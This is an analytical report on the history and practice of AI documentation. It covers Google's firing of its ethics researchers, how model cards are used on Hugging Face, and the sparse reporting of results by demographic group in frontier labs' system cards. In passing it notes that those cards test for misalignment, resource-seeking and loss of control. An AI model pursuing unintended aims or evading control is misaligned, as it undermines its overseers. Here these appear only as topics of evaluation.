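Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google for what happened to Gebru. She then wrote a script to search her corporate email. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell was retrieving her own notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) cites a source who said she was looking for evidence to support Gebru's claims. The script set off a security system, and in January 2021 Google locked her out of its network.

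Google dismissed Mitchell on February 19 for "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies. The company said investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action, according to the Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Mitchell's lawyers linked the dismissal to her complaints about race and gender equity. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, had already raised concerns about retaliation when Google suspended her.

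An employee's notes on discrimination would probably contain private information about colleagues, so Mitchell could have been both documenting mistreatment and breaking the security rules. An outsider would need to see the documents to judge whether dismissal was proportionate. On the day it fired her, Google finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure but didn't release the findings. Dean apologised to staff for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity".

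### Reorganisations from 2021 to 2024

Marian Croak took over the Ethical AI team and the other fairness groups the day before Mitchell's dismissal, reporting to Dean. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers, so Google met one of the team's demands. But several members learned of the change from the press, according to VentureBeat. Croak had shown interest in the paper and asked Gebru for a copy. Gebru, who had confided in her, found it "incredibly hurtful" that Croak had accepted the post.

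Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell considered an ally, lost some of his responsibilities in the reorganisation. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that he resigned on April 6. He went to Apple after 14 years at Google.

In May 2021, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 people. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* reported in 2022 that Google wouldn't provide a timeline or any figures for staff and funding, though Croak said the teams were still growing. Hanna, who had left that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". She was a critic who no longer worked there, but Google could easily have rebutted her by releasing a headcount.

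Hanna also told Tech Brew that getting papers approved was still slow and arbitrary, and depended heavily on who reviewed them. Google declined to say whether it had changed the process. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organisation, said that product divisions didn't have to consult the organisation, which had to persuade them that ethics would improve their products. The new structure therefore doesn't seem to have provided the leverage that the old team lacked.

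Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, saw benefits in the merger, including better tools for producing model cards and data cards automatically, which would help more teams document their work. Gebru and colleagues, however, had opposed automating datasheets.

Google broke up Gennai's Responsible Innovation team in 2024. The team had conducted more than 500 reviews in the previous year, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to OODA Loop. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai suddenly left the role and that Google moved 90% of the staff to its trust and safety team. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The breakup may have affected products more than the upheaval in Mitchell's Ethical AI team did, because Responsible Innovation had a formal part in decisions and the Ethical AI team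 didn't. But the same people could do the same reviews in another department, so the move doesn't prove that Google checked its products less carefully.

Commercial pressure led Google to move first Brain and then its responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the 2023 merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind competitors, and South China Morning Post's *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster* presents the researchers' move in 2024 as part of a wider effort to speed up development. Judging by these changes, in 2026 the research is in the same organisation as DeepMind's work on catastrophic risk, while trust and safety staff handle much of the review work. The researchers are closer to the people who build the models than Mitchell's team was, but they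 also report to the executives responsible for releasing the models.

### Hugging Face and DAIR

Mitchell joined Hugging Face later in 2021. The company runs a website where developers share models, and she worked there on a template for model cards that many developers outside Google could use.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation that studies AI with the communities it affects. She modelled it partly on the Ethical AI team. Hanna and Dylan Baker, an engineer on that team, joined her in February 2022. At DAIR she has continued to criticise large language models, and in August 2026 she said in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* that the web text used to train AI "represents hegemonic views". She received a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize founded in Sweden, in 2026.

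In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy", and said that researchers neglected documentation and even tested models on their training data. She wants funding that doesn't come from companies or the military. She cited Te Hiku Media as a model. It is a small organisation in New Zealand that builds tools for reviving languages and runs its own computing cluster instead of renting one from a company such as Google. This approach gives researchers independence, but they can't inspect Google's unreleased models or ask its engineers to change a product.

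### Criticism that a company pays for

The dispute exposed a weakness in the team's strategy. When Gebru couldn't persuade people inside Google, her fallback was to publish. But she needed Google's permission to do that, so managers who rejected the team's advice could also stop the team from publishing it. They failed to suppress this paper because Bender and her student worked at a university and Gebru no longer worked at Google. The three contributors who still worked at Google are missing from the published author list. Bender (2021) later named them in a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Mitchell is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

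Company funding doesn't always lead to this result. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which made a Microsoft product look bad. A product manager asked Gebru some questions, and the research lab promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft kept its researchers relatively separate from the business. The commercial stakes were also probably much smaller than at Google, which used language models in its search engine, a business that brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter of 2020.

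There is also evidence that the problem at Google went beyond one paper or one difficult relationship. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology. Reuters reported that the company had asked researchers to strike a positive tone on sensitive topics. After the inquiry, Google planned to involve lawyers and product staff more closely in such research. Readers therefore can't assume that Google's researchers were free to report everything they found, even if every result in a paper is correct.

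Mitchell had told executives that publishing the paper would support the argument that Google could police itself, and blocking it weakened that argument. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to ask about the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who vetted their papers and how. Disclosure would take little effort and would help readers, but it wouldn't protect the researchers' jobs. Raji, the co-author of SMACTR, concluded that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside".

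OpenAI faced similar accusations in October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

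The OpenAI case resembles Mitchell's more than Gebru's, because the employer's stated reason was the handling of information, not a paper. In both cases, outsiders can't tell a serious breach from a pretext without knowing what information was involved, and the company can withhold that as confidential. The OpenAI case also suggests that working on safety instead of fairness doesn't protect researchers from this kind of conflict.

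## How developers who share models took up the model card

The model card spread furthest on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website where Mitchell worked after leaving Google. By 2025, developers had uploaded more than 1.8 million models there, about two-thirds of them with what the site calls a model card. Most of the cards describe how the model was trained. Few appear to include test results for each group of people, which Mitchell and colleagues designed the card to report.

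### The default page on Hugging Face

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder that holds the model's files and their history. If the folder contains a text file called README.md, the site displays it on the model's main page under the label "Model card". Programmers already wrote README files to explain their software, so Hugging Face mostly gave a new name and purpose to a file many developers would have written anyway.

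Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a chapter of the company's online course, credits the idea to Mitchell and colleagues and suggests sections on intended uses, limitations and bias, training, and evaluation. It also says that cards "are not a requirement" and that developers may leave sections out. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hugging Face doesn't check a card's contents before publishing it.

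A card can begin with metadata, a few lines in a fixed format that software can read. These lines give details such as the model's language, licence and training dataset, which Hugging Face uses for its search filters. If a developer enters "fr" as the language, people looking for French models can find the model. Developers therefore have an immediate reason to fill in the metadata, but no similar reason to write about a model's limitations. Many software libraries also add metadata automatically when someone uploads a model, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*.

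In 2022, Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Mitchell published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which introduced an updated template, an annotated version with instructions, and an online form for people who don't program. In keeping with the model card's original aim, the annotated template asks developers to choose fairness measures according to which errors would do the most harm and, ideally, to break down their evaluation by factors that include population subgroup. Replicate, another site that hosts models, later introduced its own template in *A new template for model READMEs*, which also cites the model card proposal.

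### Google's Model Card Toolkit

*Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) describes how Google's toolkit filled in part of a model card automatically. Google built the toolkit around TensorFlow Extended (TFX), its software for managing a model from data preparation to launch. The toolkit used information that TFX stored about each step to fill in details such as how common each category was in the data and how well the model performed. The toolkit could also chart the model's performance on different parts of the data. The developer then added the intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations by hand.

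Developers who didn't use TFX could adopt the format but had to enter the information themselves. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, they found only one public project that used the toolkit to document a model. Companies may have used it privately, but it didn't become the usual way to write a public card. Hugging Face probably had more success because it put the card where developers already published their models.

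Google later handed the toolkit to TFX Addons, a community group, as the maintainer codesue announced in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. In April 2023, the group released version 2.0.0, which people could install without TFX. It is the last release listed in piwheels' *model-card-toolkit*. The code last changed that July, according to Ecosyste.ms' *model-card-toolkit*, and the repository has been archived and read-only since September 27, 2024. TFX Addons has archived its own repository too. Google's TensorFlow website still has a guide to the toolkit, but developers who adopt it now can't expect anyone to fix its bugs.

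### What the cards contained in October 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of Hugging Face's model cards. On October 1, 2022, the site had 74,970 model repositories, of which 32,111, or 42.8%, had a card. (The paper's main text gives 44.2%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This doesn't show that cards make models popular, since well-known laboratories are likely both to attract downloads and to write cards.

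Liang and colleagues used keywords in headings and text to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Fewer than 7% of all models on the site, including those without a card, had a card with an evaluation section. The percentages also make the cards look more thorough than they were, because a section counts as filled in however little it contains. Many of the limitations sections contained only general warnings. One developer, for example, noted that the model was built on BERT and might have inherited its biases, but did not say what those biases were or whether anyone had looked for them.

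Software tools filled in most of the sections on environmental impact. Of the 32,111 cards, 639 had such a section, and 542 of those had text from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two tools that trained the model and automatically added its estimated carbon emissions to the card. Only 97 cards had a section from any other source.

After allowing for differences between types of model, Liang and colleagues found that the share of model cards with a limitations section was falling by almost 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by about 0.2. They interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may instead reflect an influx of more casual users, such as students uploading an exercise.

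### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card brings a model more users. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they selected 92 similar models and did not change their cards.

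They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, as a proportion of its earlier downloads. To remove trends that affected the whole site, they used a difference-in-differences analysis:

effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in comparison models)

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the new cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the models with new cards and did not change significantly for the comparison models.

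Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't convincing, because the holiday fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. The difference between the batches may be due to chance. Downloads rose by an average of about 12% across all 42 models, and 16 of the models accounted for nearly all of the increase.

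The experiment therefore provides some evidence that a detailed card can attract users, but not that it reliably does. It also doesn't show which part of the card attracted them, though instructions for running the model seem more likely to have done so than a list of its limitations. Helping people avoid harmful uses was a large part of the reason for having cards, but download counts don't show whether anyone who read the card did so.

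At 40 minutes per card, lack of time probably doesn't fully explain why so many popular models had none. But that is only enough time to summarise what is already known about a model. To report error rates by skin type or accent, a developer has to find suitable test data and run the tests, which could take days.

### More cards, and more automatic ones

By 2025, the site had about 25 times as many models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million of them and found cards for 67%. The median card had 238 words, but a few enormous ones, including one of 2.8 million words, raised the average to 436. This seems to be the latest full count as of 2026.

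Part of the growth came from software that generates cards automatically. Many developers start with someone else's model and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as the card of the model it came from. About 30% of derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated. A short card may be reasonable if the original model's card is good and easy to find. But fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, so earlier test results, including any results by group, may no longer hold.

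In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation measures and the computing power it needed. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, although often superficially. These shares are much higher than those Liang and colleagues found. But the 100 cards were a small selection meant to cover different types of model, and their developers may well have been more careful than average, so the difference doesn't mean that cards had improved that much in three years.

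Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers organised their documents in very different ways. They counted 947 different section names in the documentation they analysed, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to let people compare models, and Hugging Face's metadata lets them compare facts such as licences. To compare the information about bias in two cards, a reader still has to find the right passage in each, if there is one.

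### Why authors skip the ethical sections

Bhat and colleagues studied how developers document models when they aren't required to follow the template. They assessed 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, using 22 yes-or-no questions based on the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Only 35% of the documents discussed ethics or bias, and only 32% explained when not to use the model. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had tried to reduce an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements of one.

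Thirty of the documents came from GitHub projects that didn't mention model cards. On average, the 50 from Hugging Face were no more informative than these, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. Bhat and colleagues concluded that calling the file a model card did not get developers to follow the proposal. They rated the Hugging Face cards somewhat harshly, because 44% mainly referred readers to a research paper and its contents didn't count toward the rating, though a model card is supposed to give readers that information itself.

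Developers who did write about ethics often wrote very little. One company said it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model. Leaving out this data doesn't prevent bias, because a model can pick up the same patterns from related information such as a person's address. It can also make bias harder to find, because comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group.

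One reason for these omissions is that developers have other priorities, such as releasing a product quickly, and write the documentation at the end. The ethical sections are also harder to write, because developers usually know which settings they used in training but may have no idea how their model treats different groups. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, a survey of eight people with different jobs, respondents agreed that the sections on uses and on limitations and risks were the most difficult. Yet bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the sections that people look at first when reading a card.

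Hugging Face responded by offering default text for the section on bias, risks and limitations. The text varies by model type and draws on the cards of popular models. It gives inexperienced authors a starting point, and the company reports that it increased the number of cards. However, readers can't learn anything specific to one model from a warning written to fit every model of its type.

Bhat and colleagues tried a different kind of prompt: DocML, an extension for the notebook software in which many data scientists write and run their code. It uses nudges, small reminders that encourage a choice without forcing it. While the developer works, the card's section titles appear beside the code, with short explanations and links to good examples. When the developer exports the card, DocML lists any sections still empty. It also links sections to the code they describe, to make it easier to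 update both together.

To test DocML, the researchers gave it to eight people and had another eight work without it. Everyone had learned about model cards beforehand. Each person chose one of two models and completed its card, then built another model and updated the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, and none of the other eight did. One of the three wrote about how the model might affect two particular groups, and the other two noted that the model used data on race and ethnicity.

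This result is promising but weak. If three of the 16 people were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. DocML also didn't help people notice mistakes. The researchers had put three errors in the card they handed out, and the DocML group corrected 9 out of a possible 24, compared with 10 in the other group. The study also doesn't show whether the reminders would still work after months of use, when people may have learned to ignore them.

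### Cards written by language models

Developers can now have a language model write the whole card. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They collected 2,541 models and datasets, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Language models combined the three sources into a reference card for each, and human experts checked a sample of these cards. The researchers then gave other language models only the paper, asked them to write a card and compared the results with the reference cards.

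They found that models which filled in more fields tended to be less faithful to the source. An unfaithful entry may be worse for a reader than a blank section, which at least shows that information is missing.

The ethics section had a more basic problem. Three language models had separately drafted the reference cards, and their drafts of this section were very similar. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of evidence in the sources. If the developers never tested for bias, a language model reading their papers and code has no results to report.

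In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face already invites developers who use a coding agent to let it handle the upload, the card and the metadata. An agent that can run code could in principle go beyond summarising and test how the model performs for different groups, if someone gave it test data labelled by group. But the developer would still have to ask for those tests, and might skip the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt.

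### How often cards report results by group

None of these studies counted how many cards report results by demographic group, but they suggest the share is very small. Liang and colleagues found evaluation sections in only 15.4% of cards, and those sections tended to give overall scores for the whole test set. Bhat and colleagues found concrete ethical measurements in fewer than 10% of the documents they sampled, even though more than a third of the sample was company documents and GitHub projects that had chosen to write model cards. At most one of the 50 cards from Hugging Face discussed bias at all. Although 60% of cards mentioned bias and fairness in 2025, that figure is not good evidence of testing, since a one-sentence warning would count as a mention.

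The share should not be 100%, because some models, such as those that find faults in machine parts or play video games, have no demographic groups to compare. It would be more informative to calculate the share only for models that process people's faces, voices or writing, or that make predictions about people. Nobody seems to have done this. The share would probably be higher, but based on the overall figures, at most a few thousand cards could have included results by group in October 2022.

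Hugging Face has made models much easier to find and use, partly through its model cards. A developer looking for speech recognition software can filter the models by language and licence within seconds. But the developer will usually have to test a model to find out whether it makes more mistakes with women's voices than with men's.

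## What the largest AI companies put in their cards

The largest AI companies have far more money and staff for testing than most developers on Hugging Face, and they publish much longer documents. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 for two versions of one model runs to more than 200 pages, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had asked for one or two. Most of the extra pages deal with dangerous abilities, misbehaviour by the model and general performance. Seven pages cover bias. Google and OpenAI published long safety documents in the same few weeks, with no heading on bias in at least the first 70 pages of each.

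### From the model card to the system card

OpenAI adopted the model card early. It cited the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues as the inspiration for its cards for the language models GPT-2, in 2019, and GPT-3, in 2020. The GPT-2 card advised against using the model in systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to that use. This was sensible advice for a model with so many possible uses, but it also shifted the work of testing how the model performs for different groups from the developer, who was supposed to do it before release, to thousands of people outside the company.

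DeepMind stayed closer to the original proposals. Its 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, included a model card and a datasheet for the training text, and cited Mitchell and colleagues and Gebru and colleagues for the formats. In a disaggregated evaluation, the researchers also measured how well Gopher predicted text in African American English and in English associated with white speakers. Gopher did worse on African American English, and larger models improved on both without closing the gap. So developers could test a general-purpose model by group, at least on predicting text.

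In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) credit the idea of the system card to Procope and colleagues at Meta, who in 2022 proposed documents explaining how a complex system functions. A product such as an image generator combines a model with filters, rules for users and monitoring, and a card about the model alone leaves those out. That year OpenAI drew on both model cards and system cards to document its image generator, DALL·E 2. It reported that the prompt "lawyer" mostly produced pictures of white-looking men, while "nurse" mostly produced women. OpenAI cited both kinds of card again in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, where the section on harms to particular groups now appeared alongside tests of whether the model could help people make weapons or could gather resources for itself.

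The datasheet fell out of use with this change. OpenAI declined to describe how it had put together GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety. Anthropic now covers the subject in about a paragraph, which describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Reuel and colleagues find that model and system cards have become fairly standard among developers, but the other formats have not. They suspect that developers fear revealing that they used data unlawfully. That seems plausible given the copyright suits, and it would explain why companies will publish 200 pages about a model's behaviour but say almost nothing about its training data.

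### Google's short cards

Google now divides its documentation between a short model card and a separate, much longer safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is one of the short cards. It keeps some of the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, such as intended use, limitations and ethics, but it doesn't cite their paper and contains no results for any group of people.

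The nearest thing is a test of whether the model follows Google's safety rules in several languages. The rate of violations was 5.4 percentage points higher than for the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google calls a slight regression. Readers can't tell whether it was slight, because Google publishes only the change and not the rate. An increase from 2% to 7.4% would more than triple the violations, while an increase from 40% to 45.4% would be modest. Google says its staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The card also doesn't break the figure down by language, so one language could account for most of the increase.

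The 3.8 card refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card ten times, on subjects that include the training data, the safety policies and the acceptable uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in turn refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card on nearly all the same subjects. Google forgot to change the model's name in the 3.8 card's entry on acceptable use, so the entry gives directions for finding the rules on 3.7. Google's teams had copied one another's Data Cards in much the same way.

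Some of this is reasonable, because each model builds on the one before and readers do not need the same hardware description again. It is less reasonable for limitations, which can change whenever a developer retrains a model.

The 3.7 card does contain a good deal of evidence of other kinds. It compares the model with competitors on 18 benchmarks, or standard tests, mostly of coding, office work and science. Google splits one of them into biology problems that humans can solve and problems that humans find difficult, so it does report results separately where it thinks an average would mislead. The card also summarises tests in four areas of catastrophic risk:

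- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- AI research by the model, and misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend

Google checked the model against seven levels of dangerous ability from its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's published rules for such tests, and concluded that the model had reached none of them. But it had reached the earlier "alert threshold" for a weapons level and for the cyberattack level. Google relied largely on these results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because its assessments had found no meaningful new abilities in those areas.

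### Counting pages in the long documents

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, is one of the separate safety reports, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each put everything into one system card. The page counts below are based on the headings in each table of contents, so they would leave out a paragraph on bias in a section about something else.

| Document | Bias or results by group | Dangerous capabilities | Misbehaviour or loss of control |
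|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash model card | 0 | One paragraph | None separately |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety report | 0 in the first 92 pages | 34 pages | At least 30 pages |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | 0 in the first 70 pages | Section begins on page 71 | 51 pages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | 7 pages | 45 pages | 49 pages |

The zero for Gemini 4 Argon is the least surprising, because Google wrote that document to report on its safety framework, which doesn't cover bias. The 34 pages deal with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and another eight cover safeguards against misuse.

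OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a wider scope, so the missing heading is more significant. Its first nine sections cover subjects including health advice, factual errors, and whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The closest it comes to results for a group is about two pages on users under 18. OpenAI measured how well the model followed special rules for teenagers in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders. These results matter to a vulnerable group, but they don't show whether the model serves one group of teenagers worse than another.

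OpenAI used to give bias its own section. Its October 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a written policy, still had one called "Fairness and Bias". In OpenAI's latest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the assessment of dangerous capabilities is closer to the front. It moved from section 10 in September to section 2 in November, according to the numbering in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

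"Bias" in these documents increasingly means favouring a political side. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the most on bias of the four, but only about three of its seven pages on the subject concern social groups. Those pages report results from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Many of the questions can't be answered from the information given, and the test measures whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The other four pages cover political even-handedness and election integrity, which are also the only bias results that Anthropic singles out in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

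The stereotype questions also don't measure what Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted cards to report, which is how well a model works for different groups of people. A model could avoid every stereotype about older people and still give them worse answers, for example because they phrase their questions differently. Anthropic comes closer in a short section on how well its model performs in different languages, including Indian ones.

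By comparison, Anthropic gives 27 pages to model welfare, which covers how the model describes its own circumstances and whether it shows signs of distress. Page counts only roughly indicate where the staff spent their time, since a table of error rates for ten groups would fit on half a page.

Anthropic's November card for the next version keeps the same order of main sections, judging by *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major card at length and concentrates on what is new, divides that review into 37 parts, none of them about bias against groups of people. Companies have little reason to add results on bias if even the most diligent readers don't ask for them.

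### Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before its card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to governments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, pointed to Google's commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and to a G7 code of conduct. Google had also signed a pledge that included public transparency at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its spokesperson did not tell Fortune whether the British or American government AI testing institutes had examined the model, although the British one had examined earlier Gemini models.

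Google said that the model was still a "preview" and that a more complete safety report would appear "once per model family". This has some merit, since a company that tests an early version thoroughly may have to repeat the work a month later, and a preview for a few hundred testers hardly needs a full report. But the label did nothing to protect the people who could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's websites, with some limits, and Fortune reports that Google was making it widely available to American college students.

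Bankston thought Google might have released the model before finishing its tests, or might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until every user had access. The second would be less dangerous, but outsiders could not tell which was true.

Google published a card some weeks after the launch. According to Dataconomy, experts found it sparse and noted that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google had introduced the year before. One of them, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the card contained so little information and came so late that it was impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

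Google's newer cards summarise the framework's results, but the evidence behind the summary can come later. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card of August 2026 ends with a promise that the full safety report "will be published shortly".

### What 186 developers' reports covered

Four documents can't show a trend, and Reuel and colleagues provide a much larger sample. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 were by developers who tested both their own models and other companies'. The researchers scored each on seven subjects:

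1. bias, stereotypes and harmful portrayals of groups
2. sensitive content, such as hate speech
3. unequal performance across groups
4. environmental costs
5. privacy
6. financial costs
7. the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The third subject is disaggregated evaluation under another name. Keeping it separate from the first was a good decision, because a developer can report a lot about stereotypes without checking which groups of people the model works poorly for.

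Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But they can't fully replace developers' reporting, because only the developer knows where the training data came from, how much energy the training used and what it paid content moderators.

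The researchers also interviewed developers at companies and nonprofits, who said these disclosures were a low priority unless they helped people adopt the product or the company needed them to comply with a rule. This is consistent with the page counts. Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks under a written framework for complying with the Californian and European rules on advanced AI. Customers choosing a coding assistant will look for coding scores, but results for speakers of a minority dialect help with neither adoption nor compliance.

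The contrast between developers and third parties is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each subject by keyword, and they kept only peer-reviewed work. A peer-reviewed paper about bias is bound to treat bias more thoroughly than a general report on a new model, which has to cover everything. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR, because those deal with subjects like biological weapons. The comparison therefore doesn't show that developers test little overall. The decline in developers' own reporting on bias is stronger evidence, since it compares developers with developers. The search ended in October 2025, before any of the four documents in the table appeared.

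### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers openness more generally. Its researchers, based mainly at American universities, give each company a score out of 100, with one point for each piece of information it discloses. In the third and apparently latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the average score fell almost to its level in the first edition.

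| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Submitted reports for seven companies, and the researchers' own search for six |

Google was in the middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36, and its score fell by six points from 2024. Anthropic fell by five, OpenAI by 14 and Meta by 29. All five of the large American companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. IBM, which sells mostly to other businesses, scored 95. (Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scoring.)

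The three averages are hard to compare because the assessment changed each time. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from the new method, which let companies earn points by including previously unpublished information in the reports they submitted. For 2025, the researchers changed many of the indicators. Twelve now concern how companies acquire their data, which most of them reveal very little about. These twelve are partly reworked from older indicators but cover more ways of acquiring data, which would tend to lower the scores. The mix of companies also changed, and one of the newcomers, xAI, shared the lowest score of 14.

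But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon dioxide the training emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, yet was still among the top scorers.

The index also isn't designed to measure how a model's error rates differ between groups, which Mitchell and colleagues cared about most. One of the original indicators was whether a company had evaluated unintended harms such as bias, but a company could earn that point without reporting error rates for any group. Reuel and colleagues similarly complain that the index examines risk evaluations only in aggregate.

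### Proposals for evaluation cards

Several researchers have concluded that general-purpose models need a new kind of card. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report tests and objected that the model card predates these models. The card doesn't tell developers to link each ability they claim to a benchmark, a scoring method and the prompts they used, and it has no dedicated place for safety tests.

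Their proposed card is a table of about a page that lists the languages the developer tested, the result on each benchmark, the safety results and any third-party assessment. They filled in one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using what Alibaba had published. The card lists 63 languages and 11 capability scores, but the whole safety section reads "N.A", which a customer could see at a glance.

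The template has no field for results by group of people, so it can't show when they are missing. Dhar and colleagues cite Mitchell and colleagues' paper and have no product to protect. Academics, too, seem to have stopped discussing results by group.

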